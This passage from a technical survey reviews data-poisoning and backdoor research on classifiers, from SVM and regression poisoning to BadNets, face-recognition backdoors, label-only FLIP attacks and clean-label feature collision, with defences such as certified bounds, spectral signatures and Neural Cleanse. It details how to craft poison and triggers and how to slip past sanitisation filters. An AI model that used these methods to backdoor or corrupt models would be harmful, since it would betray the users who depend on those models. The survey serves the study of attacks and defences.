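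According to *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), this approach covers SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. Mei and Zhu also applied it to topic models, which sort documents by subject, and steered the model towards topics the attacker chose.

### Feature selection and regression

Malware and spam detectors often have thousands of possible features, and developers use feature selection to keep the informative ones. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked three methods that select features while fitting a linear model. All three minimise squared error plus a penalty on the weights. LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so drops those features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties.

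The attacker could now calculate how a poison point would change the chosen features. Xiao and colleagues measured damage with the learner's own objective, computed on data without the poison. They tested the attack on a PDF malware detector and found that LASSO chose features almost at random when poison made up less than 5% of the training samples. The detector may still have worked, because different features can carry much the same information. But an attacker could use the method to promote features that are easy to change in a malicious file, which would make later evasion easier.

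In regression the label is a number, so the attacker can adjust it gradually along with the example, as in the one-parameter case above. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) was the first systematic study of poisoning attacks on linear regression, and used data from health care, loan assessment and real estate. It proposed an optimisation attack designed for regression, a fast statistical attack that needs little knowledge of the training process, and a defence with a proven upper bound on the effect of poisoning. Such attacks matter because a regression might set a drug dose or a loan's interest rate, and a moderate shift in either can do harm without any classification error. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) later added a black-box attack, applied it to a medical task, and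 tested a new defence on 26 datasets.

### Differentiating through training

Neural networks posed two problems for attacks based on optimality conditions. The first was the size of the Hessian. A network with 450,000 parameters, which is small by current standards, has a Hessian with about 200 billion entries. An attacker can avoid computing the full matrix by using only its products with vectors. The second problem was that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum to high precision, and developers usually stop training a network well before that.

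Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, dropped the optimality conditions and differentiated the training procedure itself. Gradient descent changes the parameters in small steps, each given by a simple formula. They could therefore use the chain rule to calculate how the poison point affects the final parameters, working back from the last step to the first. This ordinarily requires storing the parameters from every step, which takes too much memory. The back-gradient method instead recomputes them by running gradient descent in reverse. It works for any learner whose parameters change smoothly during training, and the attacker can stop after a limited number of steps.

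They tested it on 100 training examples at a time, either emails or programs that might be ransomware. On the spam data, poison making up 15% of the training set raised the error of two linear classifiers to as much as 30%, and that of a neural network with ten hidden neurons to 25%. They also tried poison computed for one model on another. Linear models were about as vulnerable to each other's poison as to their own. The network was somewhat vulnerable to poison computed for linear models, but poison computed for the network had much less effect on linear models.

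The method also worked with more than two classes, so the attacker could choose which mistake to cause. Against logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, with 1,000 training images, up to 60 poison points nearly doubled the overall error, a much larger increase than random label flips caused. In another test, where the attacker wanted 8s classified as 3s, 40 poison points raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and barely affected the other digits.

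Muñoz-González and colleagues found that ten optimised poison points had no significant effect on the error of a deep network. They used a convolutional network, the standard type for images, with more than 450,000 parameters, and trained it on 1,000 images of the digits 1, 5 and 6. In the same setting, ten points computed for logistic regression raised that model's error from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flips. The points computed for logistic regression had no effect on the deep network.

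The paper concludes that small amounts of poison can significantly compromise neural networks, but this is based on its results for the network with ten hidden neurons. Its only indiscriminate attack on a deep network, which used 1% poison on an easy task with three classes, failed. The failure is weak evidence that deep networks are robust, since a better optimiser or more poison might have worked, but it doesn't support the idea that results from SVMs carry over to them.

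### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, reached a similar calculation from a different question. They wanted to know which training examples were responsible for a model's prediction. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain and compare, but this is far too slow to repeat for every example. Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the result without retraining. If a training example $z$ counts for slightly more in the training loss, the loss on a test example changes at the rate

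$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{test}, \hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $H$ is the Hessian. An example has a large influence if the model fits it badly and if few other examples constrain the parameters in the same direction. To avoid inverting $H$, Koh and Liang approximated the product of its inverse with a single vector, and they could then reuse that result for every training example.

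They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining. For logistic regression on MNIST, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86, which is good given that the theory assumes a convex objective and a fully trained model.

Differentiating the influence with respect to the pixels of a training image shows how to alter that image to cause a particular error. Koh and Liang note that this attack is mathematically equivalent to the earlier one on SVMs, but they aimed it at individual test images and left the labels correct. Their classifier separated dogs from fish. It used Inception, a large pretrained image network, with every layer frozen except the last, and trained on 1,800 images. It classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591, they looked for changes to the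 training set that would flip the prediction:

| Training images altered | Test predictions flipped |
|---|---|
| 1 (0.06% of the training set) | 57% |
| 2 (0.11%) | 77% |
| 10 (0.56%) | all but one of the 591 |

Each altered image was identical to the original once its pixels were rounded to 8-bit values, so no viewer could have noticed the alterations. This also makes the attack hard to carry out, because common image files store 8 bits per colour channel, and saving an altered image in one would erase the change.

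Another reason for caution is that only the last layer was trained. That layer is a logistic regression with more features (2,048) than training images, so the clean data hardly constrains it in many directions. Koh and Liang found that the attack moved training images in those directions, and they expected the attack to get harder with more training data. The changes were also much less subtle in the last layer's features than on the screen. In those features, an altered image moved about as far as a typical image lies from the centre of its class, so a defender might detect it there.

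### Certified defences

In the regression example, the attacker's point at $x=10, y=-10$ lies far from the clean data, so a defender could delete it. If the defender rejects anything with $x$ or $y$ outside the range −1 to 1, the most harmful point the attacker can still add is $x=1, y=-1$. Three copies of that point lower the slope only from 1 to 0.94, and the attacker would need 100 to bring it to zero.

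Testing a filter like this against known attacks can't show that it will stop the next one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore looked for a limit on the damage that any attack could do. Their defender first discards all points outside a feasible set $F$ and then trains on the rest. For any parameters $\theta$, the worst-case loss is at most about

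$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}} \ell(\theta; x, y) \;+\; \epsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

where $n$ is the number of clean examples and $\epsilon$ is the amount of poison as a fraction of $n$. The first term is the average loss on clean data, and the second assumes that every poison point sits wherever the model does worst. The defender looks for the $\theta$ that makes this sum smallest. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst feasible point for the current model and adjusting the model to that point. The points it finds along the way form an actual attack, so the same calculation gives a limit on the damage and a nearly matching example, at least for a fixed filter.

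With three poison points in the regression example, $\epsilon$ is 3% and the smallest value of $U$ is 0.117. The attack with three points at $x=1, y=-1$ reaches exactly this total, but nearly all of it is loss on the poison points, and the average loss on clean data is only 0.003. The bound therefore holds, but it can be very loose when the model does not fit the poison points.

It also assumes that the average loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, which requires a large enough dataset and a suitably constrained model. The filter must not remove clean points that matter, although one threshold that Steinhardt and colleagues suggest would remove 30% of the data. The loss must be convex, which rules out neural networks unless all layers but the last are fixed. Because the calculation needs the clean data, a developer can use it to test a defence in advance but not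 to certify a dataset that may already contain poison.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to linear SVMs with two filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the centre of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. At first they assumed an "oracle" defender who knows the true centres. On 13,007 images of 1s and 7s from MNIST, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with $\epsilon$ at 30%, and the certified limit was 7%. On the dog and fish images, the maximum test error was also 4%, and the certified limit was 10%.

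Text was much easier to attack. On the IMDB film reviews, an $\epsilon$ of only 3% raised the test error from 12% to 23%, despite the oracle. Each review has 89,527 possible word features, most of them irrelevant, so a review can be unusual in many ways without being far from the centre. The gap between the certified limit and the best attack was also large for text, so the certificate gave little information about the true worst case.

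A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may include poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues gave the filters these estimated centres, an attack with $\epsilon$ at 30% raised the error on 1s and 7s from 1% to 40%. The attacker put nearly all the poison in one place, which pulled a class centre towards it and rotated the line that the slab filter uses, so that points the original slab would have rejected could pass. With $\epsilon$ at 5% or less, the poison couldn't shift the centres far enough, and the digits remained safe.

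Gradient attacks like the 2012 one did worse than the new attack because they got stuck in local optima. Mei and Zhu had described their attacker's objective as convex, which would have ruled out that problem, but they later told Steinhardt and colleagues that the description was mistaken.

### Attacks that pass the filters

The same three researchers then took the attacker's side. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class:

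- distance from the class centre
- distance along the line between the centres (the slab)
- loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included
- distance from the main directions of variation in the data, as in the PCA traffic detectors
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour

None of the existing attacks tested got past these filters. The new attacks added poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data and used two ideas to avoid detection.

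The first was to put the poison points close together. A point with several near neighbours doesn't look isolated, even if the group lies far from everything else. Koh and colleagues proved that if the learner is a two-class SVM or logistic regression, and the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex, an attacker can produce any parameters achievable with scattered points by using copies of just two distinct points, one in each class. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker could get around that by adding a little random noise to the copies.

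Clustering the poison points doesn't get them past filters based on class centres, since a small amount of poison barely moves a centre. To get past these filters, the attacker searches only among points that they would accept. Koh and colleagues built three attacks this way. One of them, the influence attack, follows the gradient, as before, and moves any point that leaves the permitted region back to the nearest permitted position.

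The other two attacks use decoy parameters, which are the parameters of a bad model that the learner might plausibly arrive at. The attacker gets them by training on the clean data plus some test examples with flipped labels, then looks for poison that leads the learner to that model. The KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker optimality conditions, chooses poison whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at the decoy parameters. This takes the same shortcut as choosing a slope of zero and solving for $x_c y_c$, and for an SVM it avoids the bilevel problem entirely. The min-max attack adapts the 2017 algorithm to find points that the current model fits badly but the decoy model fits well. Once the learner has moved towards the decoy, these points have a low loss, so the loss filter tends to keep them.

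The table shows results for a linear SVM with $\epsilon$ at 3%, which is about 124 messages added to 4,137 Enron emails or 750 reviews added to 25,000 from IMDB. The error is the lowest that the attack achieved against any of the five filters. Without poison, the error was 3% on Enron and 12% on IMDB.

| Attack | Error on Enron | Error on IMDB | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
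| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

Without the decoy parameters, the min-max attack reached only 10% error on Enron, because the loss filter caught its points. The influence attack had almost no effect on the MNIST 1s and 7s, as expected from the certificates for small amounts of poison. On all ten digits, however, the min-max attack raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

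Regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small, turned out to be a poor defence. It limits the effect of any single point, but when Koh and colleagues strengthened it, the attacks generally did more damage with the filter based on distance from the class centre in place. They suggest that a heavily regularised model can't fit both the poison and the clean data, so it fits the clean data less well.

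These attackers knew the clean training data and even the test set. Koh and colleagues did test cases where the defender used a different loss function or a quicker training method than the attacker expected. The attacks still worked against every filter except the one based on loss, which greatly reduced the damage. The poison also had to get past only automatic filters. An Enron poison message is a list of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical email, so a person reading it might spot it at once.

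Much of this difficulty comes from trying to raise the average error. The attacker has to change the model's predictions across a large part of the data, and doing that with 3% poison takes detailed knowledge of the victim. An attacker who wants only a few particular errors can leave most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Koh and colleagues point out that the backdoor attacks other researchers had published by then didn't require knowledge of the victim's model.

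## The first backdoors planted through training data, 2017–2019

An attacker who wants to raise a model's overall error needs data that outweighs the honest data. A backdoor doesn't require this, because the honest data contains no examples with the trigger and so doesn't contradict the attacker's.

A linear SVM shows how few poisoned examples this can take. Suppose that one input feature, the trigger, is zero in every honest example. The attacker takes some examples that the clean SVM scores at −2, sets their trigger feature to 1 and labels them +1. While the trigger's weight $w$ stays at zero, each has a hinge loss of 3. A weight of 3 would raise their scores to 1 and remove the loss. If the other weights stay fixed and there are $n$ poisoned examples, the SVM minimises

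$$\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 + Cn\max(0,\;3-w)$$

The best weight is $Cn$, up to a maximum of 3. With $C = 1$, three poisoned examples are enough, whether the training set has a hundred clean examples or a million.

Ordinary test data doesn't contain the trigger, so this weight would not change the SVM's clean accuracy. A neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, so a backdoor might interfere with its normal task. Experiments published in 2017 showed that the interference was usually small.

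### BadNets

In *BadNets*, the most influential of these experiments, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays a contractor to train a neural network, because training can take weeks on expensive hardware. The customer specifies the network's design, gets back the trained weights, and accepts them if the network does well on test images that the contractor hasn't seen. A dishonest contractor can add training images, change the training settings or edit the weights by hand. Gu and colleagues relied mainly on adding images.

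The customer has fixed the design, so a single ordinary network has to learn both to do the normal task and to detect the trigger and override the answer. Ideally, a second network alongside it would handle the trigger.

Gu and colleagues first tried their backdoor attack on MNIST digits, with a convolutional network that was 99.5% accurate when trained without poison. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in a corner that is always dark in the original images. They stamped it on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies the attacker's label and added them to the training set. They ran the single-pixel attack on all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. The error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of the unpoisoned network, and the attack success rate was at least 99.91%. In a harder version,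 the trigger had to make the network label every digit as the next one up. This worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and the error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the unpoisoned network.

The attack succeeded with poison making up 10% of the training set, the lowest fraction Gu and colleagues reported. That is a lot by later standards, and in some runs they had to adjust the training settings to make the network fit the poisoned examples, which someone who only contributes data couldn't do. The digit experiments therefore show that an ordinary network has enough capacity to learn a backdoor, but not how little poison an outsider would need.

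The traffic-sign experiments used 8,612 photographs of American roads and a network that finds signs and classifies them as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. The trigger, a picture about the size of a Post-it note, was meant to make the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues give no poison fraction for this test. The table shows their results in per cent.

| | Honest network | Yellow square trigger | Bomb trigger | Flower trigger |
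|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Accuracy on clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues consider the backdoored networks' average accuracy on clean images comparable to that of the normally trained network. But the network trained with the bomb trigger was 12 points less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, and a customer who checked each class separately might well have rejected it. They also stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

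Gu and colleagues then tested whether the backdoor would survive if someone reused the network. Developers often download a trained network, keep its early layers, which detect general shapes, and retrain the last few for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the backdoored American network this way on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A network derived from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore partly survived, in a weak form that caused extra errors.

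The abstract gives a larger figure, a 25% drop in accuracy. To get it, Gu and colleagues found the neurons that responded only to the trigger and multiplied their input weights by 20 before passing the network on. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean signs. Because this version depends on editing weights, the 25% figure doesn't measure the effect of poisoned data alone.

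Work on the idea predates BadNets. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites A. Geigel's 2013 article "Neural network trojan". Two months after BadNets, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described a similar danger from companies that sell trained networks.

### Poisoning a face recogniser from outside

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes a much weaker attacker than one who controls the whole of training. This attacker doesn't know the network's design, has never seen the honest training data and can add only a few images, but does choose their labels. The motivating example is an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-recognition lock to mistake them for a colleague with more access.

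The data contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. Chen and colleagues used separate images for training, making poison and testing. They counted an attack as successful only if the network chose the target person with a probability above 85%, which is stricter than the usual rule.

In the simplest attack, the attacker makes five copies of one photograph, adds slight random noise to each, and labels them with the target's name. These five images make up less than 0.001% of the training set. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies as the target, and its accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.4 points of the 97.83% reached without poisoning. But the noise changed each colour value by at most 5 on a scale of 255, so the test images were nearly identical to the five training copies, and the network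 only had to memorise one picture.

Glasses make a more useful trigger because anyone can wear them. Chen and colleagues pasted a picture of glasses onto photos of other people and labelled every photo as the target. With 57 such images, about 0.01% of the training set, the attack succeeded around 90% of the time. Glasses of a different style never activated the backdoor.

The poisoned fraction is much larger within the target's own class. The dataset has roughly 470 images per person on average, so 57 poisoned images would make up about a tenth of those labeled with the target's name. Chen and colleagues also trained on the same number of images of each person in every pass through the data, so images of the other 1,282 people didn't dilute the poison.

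An attacker can hide the trigger from anyone inspecting the data by making it faint in the training images and solid when attacking the trained model. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the poisoned faces at 20% strength. With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images still gave a success rate above 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number gave only 7.25%, perhaps because the frames cover less of the face. With 577 images, all the patterns worked more than 90% of the time. The abstract's figure of around 50 images therefore applies only to some triggers.

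Chen and colleagues also photographed five friends wearing two real pairs of glasses, from five angles with each pair. Digitally edited poison was not enough for this test, so for each friend they tested, they also added 20 real photographs of the other four to the training set. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends passed as the target in every photograph after 40 poisoned images. The other three never did, even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well, although each friend passed in at least one of the five photographs after 80 poisoned images. These rates are very rough because each is based on only five photographs, but they suggest that a physical backdoor can work, though not reliably, for a person who is not in the training set.

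Three simple defences failed. Counting the images per person didn't help because the counts were already very uneven in the clean data. Discarding the 5% of images whose pixels differed most from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues also tried a network in which every layer except the last had been trained on clean faces. The attack using purple sunglasses then needed 230 poisoned images instead of 57 to pass a 90% success rate, but an attack using one blended noise pattern needed only 11.

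### Trojaning a finished model

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, gave their attacker a downloaded model and no training data at all. The attack has three steps:

1. Choose a shape for the trigger and an internal neuron, then adjust the colours inside the shape until the neuron responds as strongly as possible.
2. For each class, construct an artificial image that the model confidently assigns to it. These images stand in for the missing training data.
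3. Retrain the later layers on the artificial images, with the correct label when there is no trigger and the attacker's label when there is.

The attacker then republishes the altered model. The attack took minutes to hours on five networks for tasks such as recognising faces and speech. Its success rate averaged about 97%, and the error on ordinary data rose by an average of 2.35 points.

This falls outside training-set attacks as defined earlier, because the victim does no training after the attacker acts. NIST would call it model poisoning. The contractor scenario in BadNets is a borderline case, since the victim there also receives a finished model. BadNets belongs here because its backdoors came mostly from added training images, and Chen and colleagues showed that such images work against a victim who trains their own model.

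### Looking for poison in learned features

Chen and colleagues' outlier filter failed on raw pixels. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) instead looked for outliers in the features, the lists of numbers that each layer of a trained network computes from an image. The trigger is the only part of a poisoned image that predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to make the later layers' features respond strongly to it. Those features should therefore separate the poisoned images from clean ones with the same label.

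Their defence first trains a network on all the data, poison included. For each label, it then finds the direction in which the features vary most and gives every image the score

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the image's features, $\hat R$ the average for that label and $v$ the direction. It deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

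Suppose 90 honest images have features scattered around 0 with a variance of 1 in every direction, and ten poisoned images are centred 10 units away. The gap between the groups adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 9$ to the variance along the line between their centres, so this line becomes the direction of greatest variation. The average of all 100 images is 1 unit along the line from 0. Each image's score is its squared distance from that average along the line, so a typical honest image scores about 1 or 2, while a typical poisoned one scores about 81.

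Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned fraction of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on the variance within each group. The guarantee requires the averages to be at least $7.7\sigma$ apart at 10% poison and $24.5\sigma$ apart at 1%. A smaller amount of poison can therefore be harder to detect, provided that it still creates the backdoor.

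"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" (2018) tested its defence on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000, about 0.5% or 1% of the whole training set. The triggers were a coloured pixel or a small X or L. In the main results, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.9% of triggered images. After one round of deletion and retraining, the success rate was within a percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained in the training set, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 93%.

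The defender must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, then delete one and a half times that many from every class, since any class could be the target. With a limit of 250, the defender deletes 3,750 images across CIFAR-10's ten classes, at least 3,500 of them clean. Losing them evidently did little harm on CIFAR-10, but it might do more on a dataset with rare classes.

The defence also assumes that poisoned images look different from their neighbours in the learned features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) broke this assumption with correctly labelled poisoned images, which the next section explains. Each test poisoned 100 of the target class's 800 images. The researchers then applied the defence to that class and used it to select 135 images. For most pairs of classes it found no poisoned images, and in its best result it found almost half. Similar limits apply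 to the method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which also searches the features of a network trained on the suspect data. Researchers still use spectral signatures, however. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts them to models that process computer code.

### Reconstructing the trigger

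Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presents a defence that needs only the trained model and some clean, correctly labelled images.

If a model has a backdoor, a small patch can turn any image into the target class. Turning every image into some other class should take a much larger change. Neural Cleanse therefore searches, for each label $y_t$, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to nearly all clean images:

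$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y_t,\, f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda |m|$$

Here $\Delta$ holds the patch's colours, and the mask $m$ sets how much of each original pixel the patch covers. The first term rewards patches that fool the model, and the second penalises large ones.

Neural Cleanse then checks whether one label has an unusually small patch, using the median absolute deviation, which ANTIDOTE also used on network traffic. Suppose the patches for five labels have sizes 10, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The median is 80, and the median distance from it is 10. The smallest patch is 70 below the median. Dividing 70 by 10, and then by a standard correction of 1.4826, gives an anomaly index of 4.7. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

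Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four by the BadNets method, poisoning 10% to 20% of the training data, and took the other two from Liu, Ma and colleagues. All six had an index above 3, while their clean versions all scored below 2. The test also wrongly flagged some individual labels, including 23 of the 1,283 people in one face recogniser.

The reconstructed patch also helps to remove the backdoor. Wang and colleagues put it on some clean images, kept the correct labels and retrained the model on them for one pass. This lowered the attack success rate from over 97% to below 7% in every model, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. Retraining without the patch reduced the success rate to 11% and 0% in the two trojaned models, but did little against the four backdoors planted through data, where the rate stayed above 93%, perhaps because trojaning alters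 only part of a model while poisoned training data affects every layer.

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that few labels have backdoors, and that the trigger works on images of every class. Wang and colleagues tested these limits. In a model for 43 traffic signs, they could no longer detect a square trigger that covered more than about 19% of the image, or reliably detect backdoors once more than eight labels had them. If a trigger affects only one original class, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the computing time. This is a serious drawback because a full search of the face recogniser already took more than five hours.

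Later attackers exploited some of these gaps. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that two versions of its attack on CIFAR-10 produced maximum indices of 1.65 and 0.81, so Neural Cleanse judged both models clean. On a larger image dataset, Neural Cleanse detected a backdoor but couldn't reconstruct the true triggers.

### Backdoors from labels alone

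All these attacks put triggers into training images. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that hired annotators could plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, even if the developer had collected the images personally. In this attack, called FLIP, the trigger is absent from the training images and appears only when the attacker uses it on the trained network.

Two earlier attacks had done something similar, but one was designed for images with several labels each and the other let the attacker design the trigger. FLIP works with a trigger chosen in advance. Like the attacks on SVMs, it starts from a bilevel problem, which for a neural network would mean differentiating through the whole of training. Jha and colleagues avoid this by imitating a network that already has the backdoor:

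1. Train an "expert" network on ordinary poisoned data, with triggers in the images, and save copies of it along the way.
2. Starting from a saved copy, take one training step on the poisoned images and another on the clean versions with adjustable labels. Change the labels to bring the two results closer together, and repeat this from many saved copies.
3. The adjusted labels are mixtures of classes. Pick the images whose mixtures most strongly favour a wrong class, and give them that class as their label.

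On CIFAR-10, FLIP changed 1,000 labels (2%) and reached an attack success rate of 99.4% with a trigger that adds a faint wave pattern to the image. Clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Flipping the labels of images that already slightly resemble the trigger is simpler, but it produces a weaker backdoor.

FLIP's 2% is strikingly low compared with the 20% or so of labels that ordinary label flipping needed to ruin a well-tuned SVM. But FLIP has to flip particular labels across the training set, which would probably take the group of colluding annotators that Jha and colleagues imagine. In their main experiments, the attacker also knew the images and the network's design, although the attack still worked when they relaxed these assumptions.

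Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied how a developer could find such labels. Most defences search the features of a network trained on the suspect labels, but that network has learned to fit the false labels, so they look normal. When FLIP targeted dogs and cats, for example, it mostly relabelled certain dogs as cats, and training on those labels moves those dogs' features towards the cats'.

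To test this explanation, Dey and Islam kept the check the same and changed only the features. The check counts how many of an image's nearest neighbours have a different label, much like the label cleaning that Paudice and colleagues had proposed for linear classifiers. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a flipped label looks more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 3% of the labels flipped to turn dogs into cats, they got these results:

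| Source of the features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same network design trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

A real defender couldn't use the last of these, since anyone who has the correct labels doesn't need to check them. But because the network's design and the check were the same, it shows that fitting the false labels caused the poor result.

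Jha and colleagues had already found that SPECTRE, a more robust variant of the spectral signatures defence, could stop FLIP. Dey and Islam confirmed this for a backdoor that makes a model classify trucks as deer. SPECTRE lowered the attack's success rate to 0.97%, but it deleted 20% of every class. Dey and Islam then used DINOv2's features to compare each image with the average of each class, and deleted images that fitted another class better than their own. This removed only 6% of the data and gave higher clean accuracy and a lower attack success rate.

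The same audit left about a quarter of the attack in place on three harder pairs of classes, including dogs and cats. Better detection scores didn't always mean better protection. Another method, Confident Learning, had a higher AUROC than the audit on two of the four pairs, but on dogs and cats it left 2.6 times as much attack success after retraining. When Dey and Islam let the attacker take the defence into account when choosing flips, their best audit failed first.

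Dey and Islam ran all their experiments on CIFAR-10, whose everyday subjects suit a general image model such as DINOv2. There might not be a public model that good for medical scans or malware. FLIP may also be less dependable than Jha and colleagues reported. Dey and Islam reproduced its result with the wave pattern as the trigger, at 99.7%, but with a small patch in the corners they got only 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%.

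## Poisoned images with correct labels, 2018–2021

The backdoor attacks of 2017 mostly used images with wrong labels, which a person checking the data could spot. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), Turner, Tsipras and Mądry hid 100 such images among 50,000. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. About 20 of the 100 were among the 300 worst-fitting images, and several were obviously mislabelled.

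This check fails against a clean-label attack, because every poisoned image still appears to match its label. The attacker also doesn't need to control the labelling. They can put altered pictures on the web, wait for a developer to collect them, and let the developer's staff label them correctly. The influence-function attack of 2017 already kept the labels correct, but its victim retrained only the last layer of a network. Much of the later work was about victims who train more of the network.

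### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, proposed a simpler method called feature collision. The attacker chooses a target $t$, which is the test image they want the network to get wrong, and a base image $b$ from the class they want it mistaken for. They then look for the poison image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

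where $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network's second-to-last layer computes from $x$. The first term is small when the poison and the target have nearly the same features. The second is small when the poison's pixels stay close to the base image, so that a person would still give it the base image's label. A larger $\beta$ makes the alteration harder to see but leaves the features further from the target's. Both terms can be small at once because very different images can produce similar features.

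Suppose the target is a particular photograph of a fish and the base image shows a dog. The poison looks like a dog and has the label "dog", but its features are close to those of the fish. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes rotates to put the poison on the dog side, so the model classifies the fish as a dog too.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on transfer learning, where the victim keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only a new last layer. They used the same network and the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, with 1,800 clean training images and one poisoned image. They made each of 1,099 test images the target in turn, and the attack succeeded every time, whereas Koh and Liang had reached 57% with one altered image. Accuracy on the other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The attacker knew the pretrained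 network's weights but not the victim's training data.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that the 100% success rate is not a general result. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. With many more images than weights, the classifier might misclassify the poison, and the target's classification might not change.

The attack was much weaker when the victim retrained every layer. This test used CIFAR-10 and a small network with 74.5% accuracy, trained from pretrained weights rather than from scratch. A single poison failed because the early layers learned to distinguish it from the target, which moved the poison's features back among those of its own class. Shafahi and colleagues therefore used 50 poisons (0.1% of the training set), each made from a different base image, and blended a copy of the target into every one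 at up to 30% opacity. The network then classified about 60% of target birds as dogs and 53% of target aeroplanes as frogs. The success rate rose to 70% on the 50 aeroplanes that the network classified with the least confidence. Xu and colleagues later also found higher success on images that clean models classified less consistently.

The blending makes the clean-label condition somewhat harder to meet. Shafahi and colleagues concede that the frog images with a faint aeroplane blended in don't always look clean, although someone who didn't know the target might not notice.

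### Attacking an unknown network

Feature collision also requires knowledge of the victim's network, since two images with the same features in one network may have different features in another. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) relaxed this requirement with the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target with several poisons in feature space, so no single poison has to match the target's features.

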